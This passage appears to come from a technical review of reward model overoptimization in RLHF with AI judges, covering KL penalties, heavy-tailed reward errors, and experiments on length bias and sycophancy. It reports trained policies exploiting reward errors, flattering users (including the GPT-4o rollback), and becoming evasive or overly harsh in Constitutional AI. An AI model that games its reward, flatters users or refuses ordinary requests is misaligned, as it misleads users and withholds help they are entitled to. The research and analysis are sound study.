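This is lower than s but always rises with it. The two-judge example fits this formula while f is harmless, because the noise is 0.5f and the policy's average quality is 80% of its average reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall to responses unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than anybody wants.

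Larger reward models and more labels reduced overoptimization. A larger policy did not make it worse, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model, when quality is measured by win rates that GPT-4 judges. In those experiments, adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

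### How much pressure is safe

Developers can avoid the decline by stopping training before the peak, and many do. A KL penalty seems to help mainly by working much like early stopping. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

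The right stopping point depends on how much the reward model has been able to learn. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within K nats of the SFT model and learns about these rewards only from M comparisons can raise the average true reward by at most

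$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt.

In this formula, K limits the gain even for a policy that knows every reward exactly. The term with M applies because a policy can't do better than picking the best response that appeared in the comparisons. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), more optimization yields no real improvement and may exploit mistakes in the learned reward. A hundred times as many labels raise this threshold by only 4.6 nats. A formula of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in performance in experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

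This makes the reply more precise, but the limit applies only to labels that come from the true reward, with or without random noise, and judge B's labels do not. A policy trained on judge B's labels gains 0.894√(2K) in quality however many the developer buys, and f rises along with that gain. If p were 1, a developer following the rule would consider about 22,000 comparisons enough to justify a distance of 10 nats. At that distance, 16% of the responses from judge B's policy would be harmful.

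Distance from the SFT model is also an imperfect measure of risk. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a learned reward can already be badly wrong about responses that the SFT model often writes. Training can then exploit the error by making those responses more frequent, without moving the policy far. A policy that goes from flattering users in 20% of its responses to 80% has moved by only 0.83 nats if nothing else changes.

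### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, without being any more useful.

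Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that one response in a trillion has an error above 10,000. A policy could produce such responses once in every thousand and otherwise behave like the SFT model. This would raise its average reward by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. If the reward were bell-shaped with standard deviation 1, the same divergence would allow a gain of at most 0.2 points. The penalty hardly restrains this policy because KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, regardless of what the newly common responses are like.

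Real reward models may not make such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly evidence of light tails. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model would score very highly. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would have moved a policy about 13 nats from its starting point and raised its reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

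A developer can also prevent the problem by using a reward with a fixed maximum, as Lee and colleagues' direct scoring method did by rescaling every score to between −1 and 1. A fixed maximum wouldn't remove an ordinary bias such as judge B's.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. Judge B's errors meet these conditions only while f is harmless, because once high values of f do harm, the errors are no longer independent of true quality.

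Independence requires more than errors that average to zero at every level of quality. Suppose the reward is exactly right for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones, with errors large enough that some of them score above the best. The highest scores will then mostly go to middling responses with large positive errors. As selection becomes stricter, the average quality of the chosen responses falls back to what it was before any selection.

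Kwa and colleagues suspect that a link between error and quality explains the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed. They conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain RLHF's success so far.

### Worst cases and likely cases

Several theorems show that small average errors can still lead to very bad outcomes. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that for any fixed average error on test data, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a poor policy, and that penalties for moving away from a reference policy don't remove the problem. They also prove that a low enough error guarantees a good policy on a given distribution, but the error may have to be very low. To rule out a large mistake about a response that makes up one millionth of the data, a developer would need an average error of around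 one in a million, which an agreement rate from a few thousand pairs can't establish.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result about values in general. However small a mismatch is allowed between human values and a proxy, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic. The proof constructs one that matches human values everywhere except in a tiny region around the worst outcome.

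*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a less contrived error. An agent can reach a very valuable goal, but only after long stretches in an ordinary state. It can also stay in an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. If the learned reward gives this intermediate state a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent maximizes its average reward by staying there forever. Judges that score agents on long tasks could make this mistake by rewarding signs of progress.

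These results show what can happen, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* acknowledges that its theorem doesn't indicate how often training would produce a catastrophic proxy, and that the proxy in its proof is not a natural one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related point about "hackable" rewards. Researchers call a learned reward hackable if it ever ranks the worse of two policies higher, which almost any imperfect reward will do. That alone doesn't show that the resulting policy is harmful, or even worse than the starting policy.

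*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer to a claim about likelihood. As Aouad and colleagues summarize it, the paper presents a model in which an agent that pursues a flawed objective over a large set of outcomes causes a catastrophe with high probability. The same paper notes that known cases of agents exploiting flawed rewards have usually been benign. It is unclear how much of the paper's model applies to a chat assistant trained for a few nats on a judge's labels.

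The effect of an error also depends on the path that training takes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient methods, which most RLHF uses. One harmful error is scoring a bad response somewhat above the policy's current average but below the best response. The policy wouldn't ultimately settle on that response, but training can stall near it, which slows improvement in true quality. Scoring such a response too low should do less damage and may even speed up training, but both errors count the same in an agreement rate.

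### Features that the judge ignores

A judge can also be biased by omission. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an agent that optimizes only some of the attributes a person cares about, in a world where improving one attribute eventually means giving up another. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system wants a high sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. The system optimizes only advertising revenue and engagement quality, and limited space and attention keep the sum of the four squared values at or below 100.

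Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, that diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, and that none can fall below zero. The total is 17.6. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the attributes it measures, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero. The total can therefore improve at first and still end lower than it started.

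The loss in this version is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, the person can end up arbitrarily badly off whichever attributes the proxy leaves out. Going far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Their result also applies to optimization that continues indefinitely. A judge that scores clarity and completeness but can't check accuracy creates a similar risk if accuracy competes with the other two, for instance because an honest "I don't know" looks incomplete. If accurate answers also tend to be clear, training on clarity may improve both for a while.

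Their paper also offers two remedies. The agent could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has listed those attributes, and a KL penalty only approximates it, because it discourages all changes alike. Alternatively, the person could keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. Each round is then an improvement if the agent wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates. If the agent might waste resources, the safest choice in their model is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

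### Fresh labels from the same judge

In language model training, the counterpart of updating the proxy is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses and refit the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate the benefit by splitting training into k rounds of equal length. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k).$$

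By this formula, k rounds move the peak k times further out and make it k times as high. The researchers warn that the formula can't hold for arbitrarily large k, and they did not test it.

Relabelling works by correcting the reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar responses. The benefit depends on the labels being right about those responses, which the design of the experiments guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

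An AI judge with a systematic error will make the same error in every round. If judge B labels the new policy's responses, it will again rank them by q + 0.5f, and the next reward model will learn the same bonus. Suppose each round uses β = 1 and starts from the previous round's policy. After four rounds, the average q is 4 and the average f is 2, the same as after a single round with β = 0.25.

Fresh human labels would do better here. At the start of the fourth round, 7% of responses have f above 3, so nearly 13% of pairs contain exactly one such response. Raters who recognized the harm would now often disagree with judge B, which they had almost no opportunity to do on the original test pairs. Measuring agreement again on the trained policy's responses is therefore a better check than the initial rate, if the raters can see what is wrong.

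Once developers have identified the favoured feature, they can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with the user's false belief. For judge B, subtracting 0.5f would restore the correct reward. The method requires a way to detect the feature in each response, so it can't correct a bias that nobody has noticed.

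## What training experiments show about amplified errors

Researchers can test whether training amplifies a bias by measuring how strongly the labels favour a feature, training a policy on those labels, and then measuring how much more common the feature has become. Few studies report both measurements on the same scale, and several of the best used human labels or a mix of human and AI labels. These studies are still relevant to AI feedback because a reward model learns a bias in the same way whether the labels come from people or an AI.

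### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues fitted a reward model to each of three preference datasets, then used it to train a policy based on Llama 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers labeled by upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of replies that a language model wrote under different instructions, such as one to be helpful and one to be unhelpful, and the instructions determined the label.

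| Dataset | Labels favouring the longer answer | Pairs on which the reward model favours the longer answer (estimate) | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 76% | 100 → 230 | 2.3 times |
| Stack | 59.6% | 69% | 203 → 257 | 1.3 times |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 73% | 59 → 94 | 1.6 times |

The estimates for the reward models come from the correlations between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt, which were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. If score and length are both normally distributed, the formula used earlier for judge B, 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, converts a correlation into the share of pairs in which the longer response scores higher.

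All three reward models favoured longer answers more often than their labels did. In WebGPT, the labels favoured the longer answer 55.7% of the time and the reward model did so about 76% of the time, so the model's margin above an even split was 4.5 times as large. That ratio was about 1.9 for Stack and 1.8 for RLCD.

Some of this increase comes from fitting a score to noisy choices. If raters picked the longer answer 56% of the time on every pair, and nothing but length affected their choices, an accurate reward model would score the longer answer higher 100% of the time.

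The WebGPT labels had the weakest bias toward longer answers, but they produced the policy whose answers lengthened most. Stack's answers had less room to grow because they were already close to the length limit. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the size of a bias in the labels can be a poor guide to its size in the policy.

Singhal and colleagues compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after training to see what the policies had learned besides writing longer answers. These within-length gains made up 2% of the total gain in reward for WebGPT, 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack. Almost all of the WebGPT gain therefore came from longer answers.

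Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. When a pool of simulated annotators compared the resulting policies with the SFT model, the length-only policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets. Policies trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Even if the annotators favoured long answers, that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave longer answers than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. They suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add detail.

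They tried to remove the length bias by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, with mixed results. On Stack, this removed the link between score and length, and the new policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model had (148 tokens against 203). The simulated annotators preferred the new policy to the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, although the balanced labels no longer favoured length on average. On WebGPT, the reward model became barely more accurate than chance, and PPO could not raise its score.

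The RLCD result shows that a bias can remain in the reward model even when it no longer appears in the average label. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models through training and found that most pairs had little effect on them. The models made confident predictions mainly on pairs where length suggested an answer, and in most of their confident mistakes they chose the longer response.

The amount of amplification depends on the task. Tripling the weight of the KL penalty shortened the average answer on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120 but hardly changed length on the other two datasets, though these are small models from 2023. Lee and colleagues found that length explained much of the improvement in summaries but little of it in helpful replies.

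### Sycophancy

Longer answers can be better, but *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is more clearly a fault, at least when the user is wrong.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first looked for sycophancy in human preference labels. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and fitted a regression to predict which response the human rater chose. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the raters also favoured truthful responses.

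If the responses were otherwise equal, the earlier calculation for small biases implies that a six-point effect would multiply the odds of a sycophantic response by 11 when β is 0.1.

The results on sycophancy were mixed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues used the reward model that Anthropic had built for Claude 2 from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the chosen responses became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to what the user seemed to like during its own reinforcement learning.

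This is consistent with the theory, because the outcome depends on how all the rewarded features combine in the responses a particular model writes. If sycophantic responses also tend to be less truthful, the reward for truthfulness can outweigh the reward for agreement.

A reward model can also leave a fault in place without amplifying it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive responses that endorsed them. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model preferred these responses to helpful corrections 45% of the time. This comparison was deliberately severe, because they had selected the persuasive responses for a high score from a similar reward model. They then used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 responses from a model prompted to be sycophantic. About 75% of the chosen responses to the hardest misconceptions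 were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when they used an ideal reward that always preferred the truth.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracks sycophancy through training in three families of models whose developers had published checkpoints from every stage. The first benchmark measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and the second measures how often it agrees with an opinion the user has stated. The third covers personal advice and measures how often a model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

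| Behaviour | Model | After SFT | After preference training | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% | 48.0% | 0.81 |
| Abandons a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% | 1.15 |
| Abandons a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% | 0.79 |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8% | 91.8% | 1.00 |
| Agrees with an opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 1.15 |
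| Agrees with an opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8% | 92.0% | 2.06 |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 74.2% | 0.88 |
| Flatters in personal advice | OLMo 3 7B | 83.9% | 87.9% | 1.39 |
| Flatters in personal advice | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5% | 73.7% | 0.96 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. Tülu 3 is the most relevant case because its developers used GPT-4o to label the preference data. Preference training doubled the model's odds of agreeing with an opinion but cut its odds of abandoning a correct answer by a fifth.

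Supervised fine-tuning had much larger effects. It raised scores for personal advice by 27 to 35 points and scores for agreement with opinions by 8 to 20 points. OLMo 3's largest later increase was in agreement with opinions, which rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. This increase came after preference training, during reinforcement learning that mainly rewards answers a program can check.

These results are consistent with the theory of amplification, which predicts an increase only when the reward favours sycophantic responses. They suggest that ordinary preference datasets often don't favour such responses by much. Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training texts activated an internal direction they had linked to sycophancy. For two of the three families, preference data scored about as high on average as supervised fine-tuning data. But these averages don't measure the difference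 in sycophancy between chosen and rejected responses, which is what preference training amplifies.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory by measuring reward gaps across several models and datasets, in some cases after deliberately biasing the labels. They report that the gaps predicted the direction of change and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. Experiments with added bias show that the mechanism works, but not how often ordinary labels trigger it.

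Rates of changed answers can also be misleading. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how firmly a model held its answer from how far a user's claim moved it. For an answer a and a suggested alternative x, they define

$$\text{lead} = \log p(a) - \log p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{lead without the claim} - \text{lead with the claim}.$$

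A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. With a lead of 1 and a push of 1.5, it switches. If training raises the lead to 3 and the push to 2, the model keeps its answer even though the claim now influences it more. Training tends to make models firmer in their answers, so they can switch less often even as claims influence them more.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. All the base models, which were trained only to predict text, were influenced by claims in the prompt, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. They mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected. Every later checkpoint changed its answers more often, including those that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the behaviour can appear without preference training.

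The two studies seem to conflict on this last point. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers more often than their fine-tuned versions. However, Yang's simulated users offered justifications and citations as well as objections, so the base models may have been responding to claims in the text, a behavior Yao and colleagues also observed. Yao and colleagues list other conflicting results from 2026, including one study that found capitulation grew mainly during preference training.

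Language models scored the responses in all three of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on sycophancy generally doesn't check whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it after users complained of flattery. OpenAI blamed feedback from people. In a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

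In a longer account in May, which Willison (2025) quotes in part on his blog, OpenAI said the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

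Changing the weights on combined rewards can reverse the direction of training even when the labels stay the same. In a hypothetical example, the main reward scores flattering responses 0.3 points below plain ones, and the reward from user ratings scores them 0.5 points above. With weights of 90% and 10%, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.22 points. With equal weights, it raises the combined reward by 0.1 points. At a β of 0.1, training with the first combination cuts the odds of flattery to about a ninth, while training with the second nearly triples them. A bias that is harmless in one combination of rewards can therefore determine the direction of training in another.

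Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations found no serious problem, and in A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, people seemed to like the new model. The newsletter Interconnects notes that these tests measured engagement time and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings were the same kind of signal as the new reward, so the tests were poorly suited to showing that the signal was misleading. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the good results with users.

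The company called its explanation an early assessment. It attributed the flattery to several changes at once, so we can't tell from the explanation how much came from the ratings. To the extent that the ratings caused it, a judge that matched them perfectly would have been just as misleading.

### Harsh and formulaic replies

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that too much training on AI labels caused a different problem. They used human labels for helpfulness, but had a language model label about 183,000 pairs for harmlessness. For each pair, they gave the model one of 16 written principles, such as choosing what a wise, ethical and polite person would say.

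The resulting policies were much less harmful than the model they started from, but with too much training they developed new faults. Some became overly harsh towards users who asked harmful questions. Others added stock reassurance to most replies to such questions, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Like a compliment, such a phrase might look fine in a single comparison. Bai and colleagues give examples of the problem but don't relate its frequency to a bias in the labels, so one can't calculate an amplification ratio.

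The researchers found several remedies by reading the policies' responses. They reworded principles to discourage overreaction, used many principles instead of one, and made the labels less confident. When the judge reasoned aloud before choosing, its labels were nearly always probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and training on them led to more extreme responses. Limiting every label to between 40% and 60% worked best.

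This limit does not change which response a label favours, so the judge's agreement rate stays the same. But a label of 99% trains the reward model towards a score gap of 4.6 points, and a label of 60% towards a gap of 0.4. With the same β, the smaller gap moves the policy much less from its starting point. The remedy therefore probably worked at least partly by reducing optimization pressure.

In the same study, the human labels seem to have made a policy evasive. They came from an earlier project in which the team had asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless response, which probably favoured replies such as "I can't answer that". The policy trained on those labels scored worse for harmlessness late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it had become increasingly evasive. The policy trained on AI labels was almost never evasive. The comparison is somewhat unfair to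 the human labels, because the people who evaluated the policies had instructions to prefer open, thoughtful replies, and the earlier labellers did not.

### Noisy labels and a consistent judge

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared human and AI labels to find out whether researchers could develop training methods using cheap simulated annotators and expect the results to hold for human ones. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example responses, sampled pairs of its responses to another 10,000 instructions, and collected labels from crowdworkers and from language models.

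Their pool of 13 simulated annotators each combined a model with a prompt. Five used GPT-4, four ChatGPT and four text-davinci-003. In one prompt, the researchers told the model to prefer long responses, and in another, short ones. To imitate human inconsistency, they reversed 25% of the pool's labels at random before training. Without the reversals, the pool matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, almost as often as another crowdworker did (66%).

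The simulation ranked systems in nearly the same order as people did. Dubois and colleagues measured each system's win rate against text-davinci-003 twice, once with simulated labels and evaluators and once with human ones. The correlation between the rankings was 0.98, where 1 means the same order. That figure includes existing models such as GPT-4, for which only the evaluator differed. Without those models, the correlation was 0.94 across a handful of systems. Both rankings put PPO first among the methods tested with people, ahead of picking the best of 1,024 responses.

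Methods can rank the same under simulated and human feedback even if the policies trained on simulated labels don't perform well with human evaluators. When crowdworkers evaluated the PPO policy trained on the noisy simulated labels, its win rate was 43%, no better than the SFT model's 44%.

The table compares the four sources of labels. Variability is how often, on average, a new label from a source differs from the majority of three other labels from the same source.

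| Source of labels | Agreement with human majority | Variability | Overoptimization | Human win rate of PPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 66% | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| Pool with 25% of labels reversed | about 58% (estimate) | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| Pool without reversals | 65% | 0.26 | No | – |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 0.10 | No | 50% |

With the single GPT-4 prompt, which gave nearly the same answer each time, the win rate kept rising with optimization pressure throughout the range tested. The researchers then varied each part of the simulation separately and found that the random reversals caused most of the overoptimization, while using many annotators added a little. In tests with reversal rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, overoptimization first appeared at 25%.

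This is consistent with the argument that random errors average out, because they do so only with enough labels. By the earlier formula, 10,000 labels with 25% reversed carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones, and a reward model fitted to so little information makes mistakes of its own. These mistakes stay fixed while the policy trains, so random errors in the labels can become systematic errors in the reward, which the policy can exploit just as it would exploit a judge's bias.

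Each source of labels also supplied the evaluator for its own curve, so the experiment doesn't establish that a consistent judge is safer. GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and measured the win rate of the policies trained on them. If GPT-4 overrated some feature, more of that feature would have raised both the reward and the win rate, and the curve would have kept rising. The curve shows that a reward model can imitate a consistent judge well enough to withstand heavy optimization, but not that people would keep preferring the result.

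GPT-4's consistent choices also differed from people's. Dubois and colleagues removed much of the noise by comparing the majority of four GPT-4 labels with the majority of four human labels, and the two still disagreed on about a third of pairs. Some noise remained in the human majority, so GPT-4's actual error rate may have been lower.

When crowdworkers evaluated a PPO policy trained on the GPT-4 labels, it won 50% of the time, six points more than the SFT model but five points less than the policy trained on human labels. Yet GPT-4 had matched the human majority almost as often as another crowdworker did, and its labels were far less noisy. The human labels had an advantage because crowdworkers both supplied them and evaluated the policies, so they could reward their own habits. Crowdworkers also evaluated only one GPT-4 policy, after 30 steps of training, so the experiment does not show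 where its human win rate would have peaked.

Noise made the simulated labels worse for training, since the GPT-4 labels produced a better policy than the noisy pool's labels did. But it also made overoptimization visible, so a developer would have known to stop training. A developer who used one consistent judge for both labels and evaluation would have seen no reason to stop, even if the policy had stopped improving by human standards.

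PPO made responses longer with both human and simulated labels. Crowdworkers preferred the longer response in 62% of pairs, and the simulated pool did in 64%. The SFT model's responses averaged 278 characters. PPO raised the average to 683 after 40 steps with human labels and to 863 after 80 steps with simulated labels. But with human labels, the average had fallen to 496 by step 200, well after the policy's win rate had peaked. Increasing length therefore can't explain the decline in win rate, so the policy must have been exploiting some other mistake in the reward.

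## Which properties of a judge predict the trained model's quality

Agreement rate and reward-model accuracy have not consistently predicted policy quality. Lee and colleagues found two judge prompts for which the better-scoring prompt produced the worse policy. One reason is that both measures depend only on which of two responses scores higher, while training also depends on the size of the difference.

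### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each difference, so it doesn't measure reward variance.

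Policy-gradient methods make a response more probable if it scores above the policy's average, and the size of the change depends on how far above. If all the usual responses score about the same, the policy hardly moves. In the simplest case, where each response has its own parameter and there is no KL penalty, the policy's average true quality g rises at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\big(g(y) - \bar g\big),$$

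where the bars mark averages over the policy's responses.

For example, suppose a policy gives poor, fair and good answers to a prompt a third of the time each, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score these responses on a scale from −1 to 1.

| | Gibberish | Poor | Fair | Good | Pairs ranked correctly | Initial rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | – | – |
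| Reward model A | −1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.001 |
| Reward model B | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 of 6 | 0.028 |

Reward model B improves the policy 25 times as fast as reward model A, although B ranks the poor answer above the fair one. A also limits how good the policy can become. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy for A multiplies the odds of the good answer over the poor one by 1.22, while the optimal policy for B multiplies them by 148. Rescaling A's scores to a standard range would not help, because the gap between the gibberish and the other answers already takes up nearly the whole range. A developer could multiply the scores by 50, but this would magnify any small errors in them.

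The ranking of the two reward models depends on the policy. If an untrained policy wrote gibberish half the time and each of the other answers a sixth of the time, A would improve it faster than B (0.25 against 0.19), because A separates gibberish from the other answers more sharply.

Razin and colleagues prove general versions of these points. The training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum ten times as long. They also prove that some perfectly accurate reward models train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate ones train it quickly. Two starting policies can also need different reward models. These proofs show what can happen, namely that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well and others don't.

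To test this, they trained five reward models for a policy based on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human preferences. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy and how many from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
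|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. In the first passes, some of the five imperfect reward models improved the policy faster than ArmoRM itself.

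These correlations rest on only six reward models, and the negative ones are strongly influenced by the sixth, which the researchers built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the other five in exactly the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But a developer who had tested those five only on UltraFeedback's responses would have ranked them nearly backwards.

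High variance also speeds up the learning of mistakes. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM and sometimes fell. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four publicly available reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gain in its own score, but this did not carry over to true quality. Low variance can be useful when a policy is already moving too far, which is probably part of why less confident labels helped in *Constitutional AI*.

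### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had already measured how closely accuracy tracks policy quality. They trained ten reward models on copies of the same preference data with different shares of the labels reversed at random. Each reward model in turn served as the true standard for the other nine. For each of the 90 combinations, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

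$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward from training on the imperfect reward model}}{\text{gain in true reward from training on the true one}}.$$

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 when the researchers trained the policy with PPO. More accurate reward models therefore tended to give better policies, but reward models of similar accuracy could give quite different ones.

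Random noise alone would leave a much tighter link. Under the earlier assumption of independent, normally distributed noise, a reward model's accuracy A determines what share of any gain in its score is real:

$$\text{real share} = \cos^2\big(180^\circ \times (1 - A)\big).$$

At 75% accuracy, half the gain is real, and at 85%, about four fifths is. Wen and colleagues compared their best-of-n results with this noise formula and found clear outliers. When they used one reward model as the standard, true quality hardly fell under heavy selection. When they used another, it fell for nearly all the imperfect reward models, including some of similar accuracy. The formula never predicts a fall, so these reward models must have had other kinds of error, even though the researchers had added only random errors to the labels.

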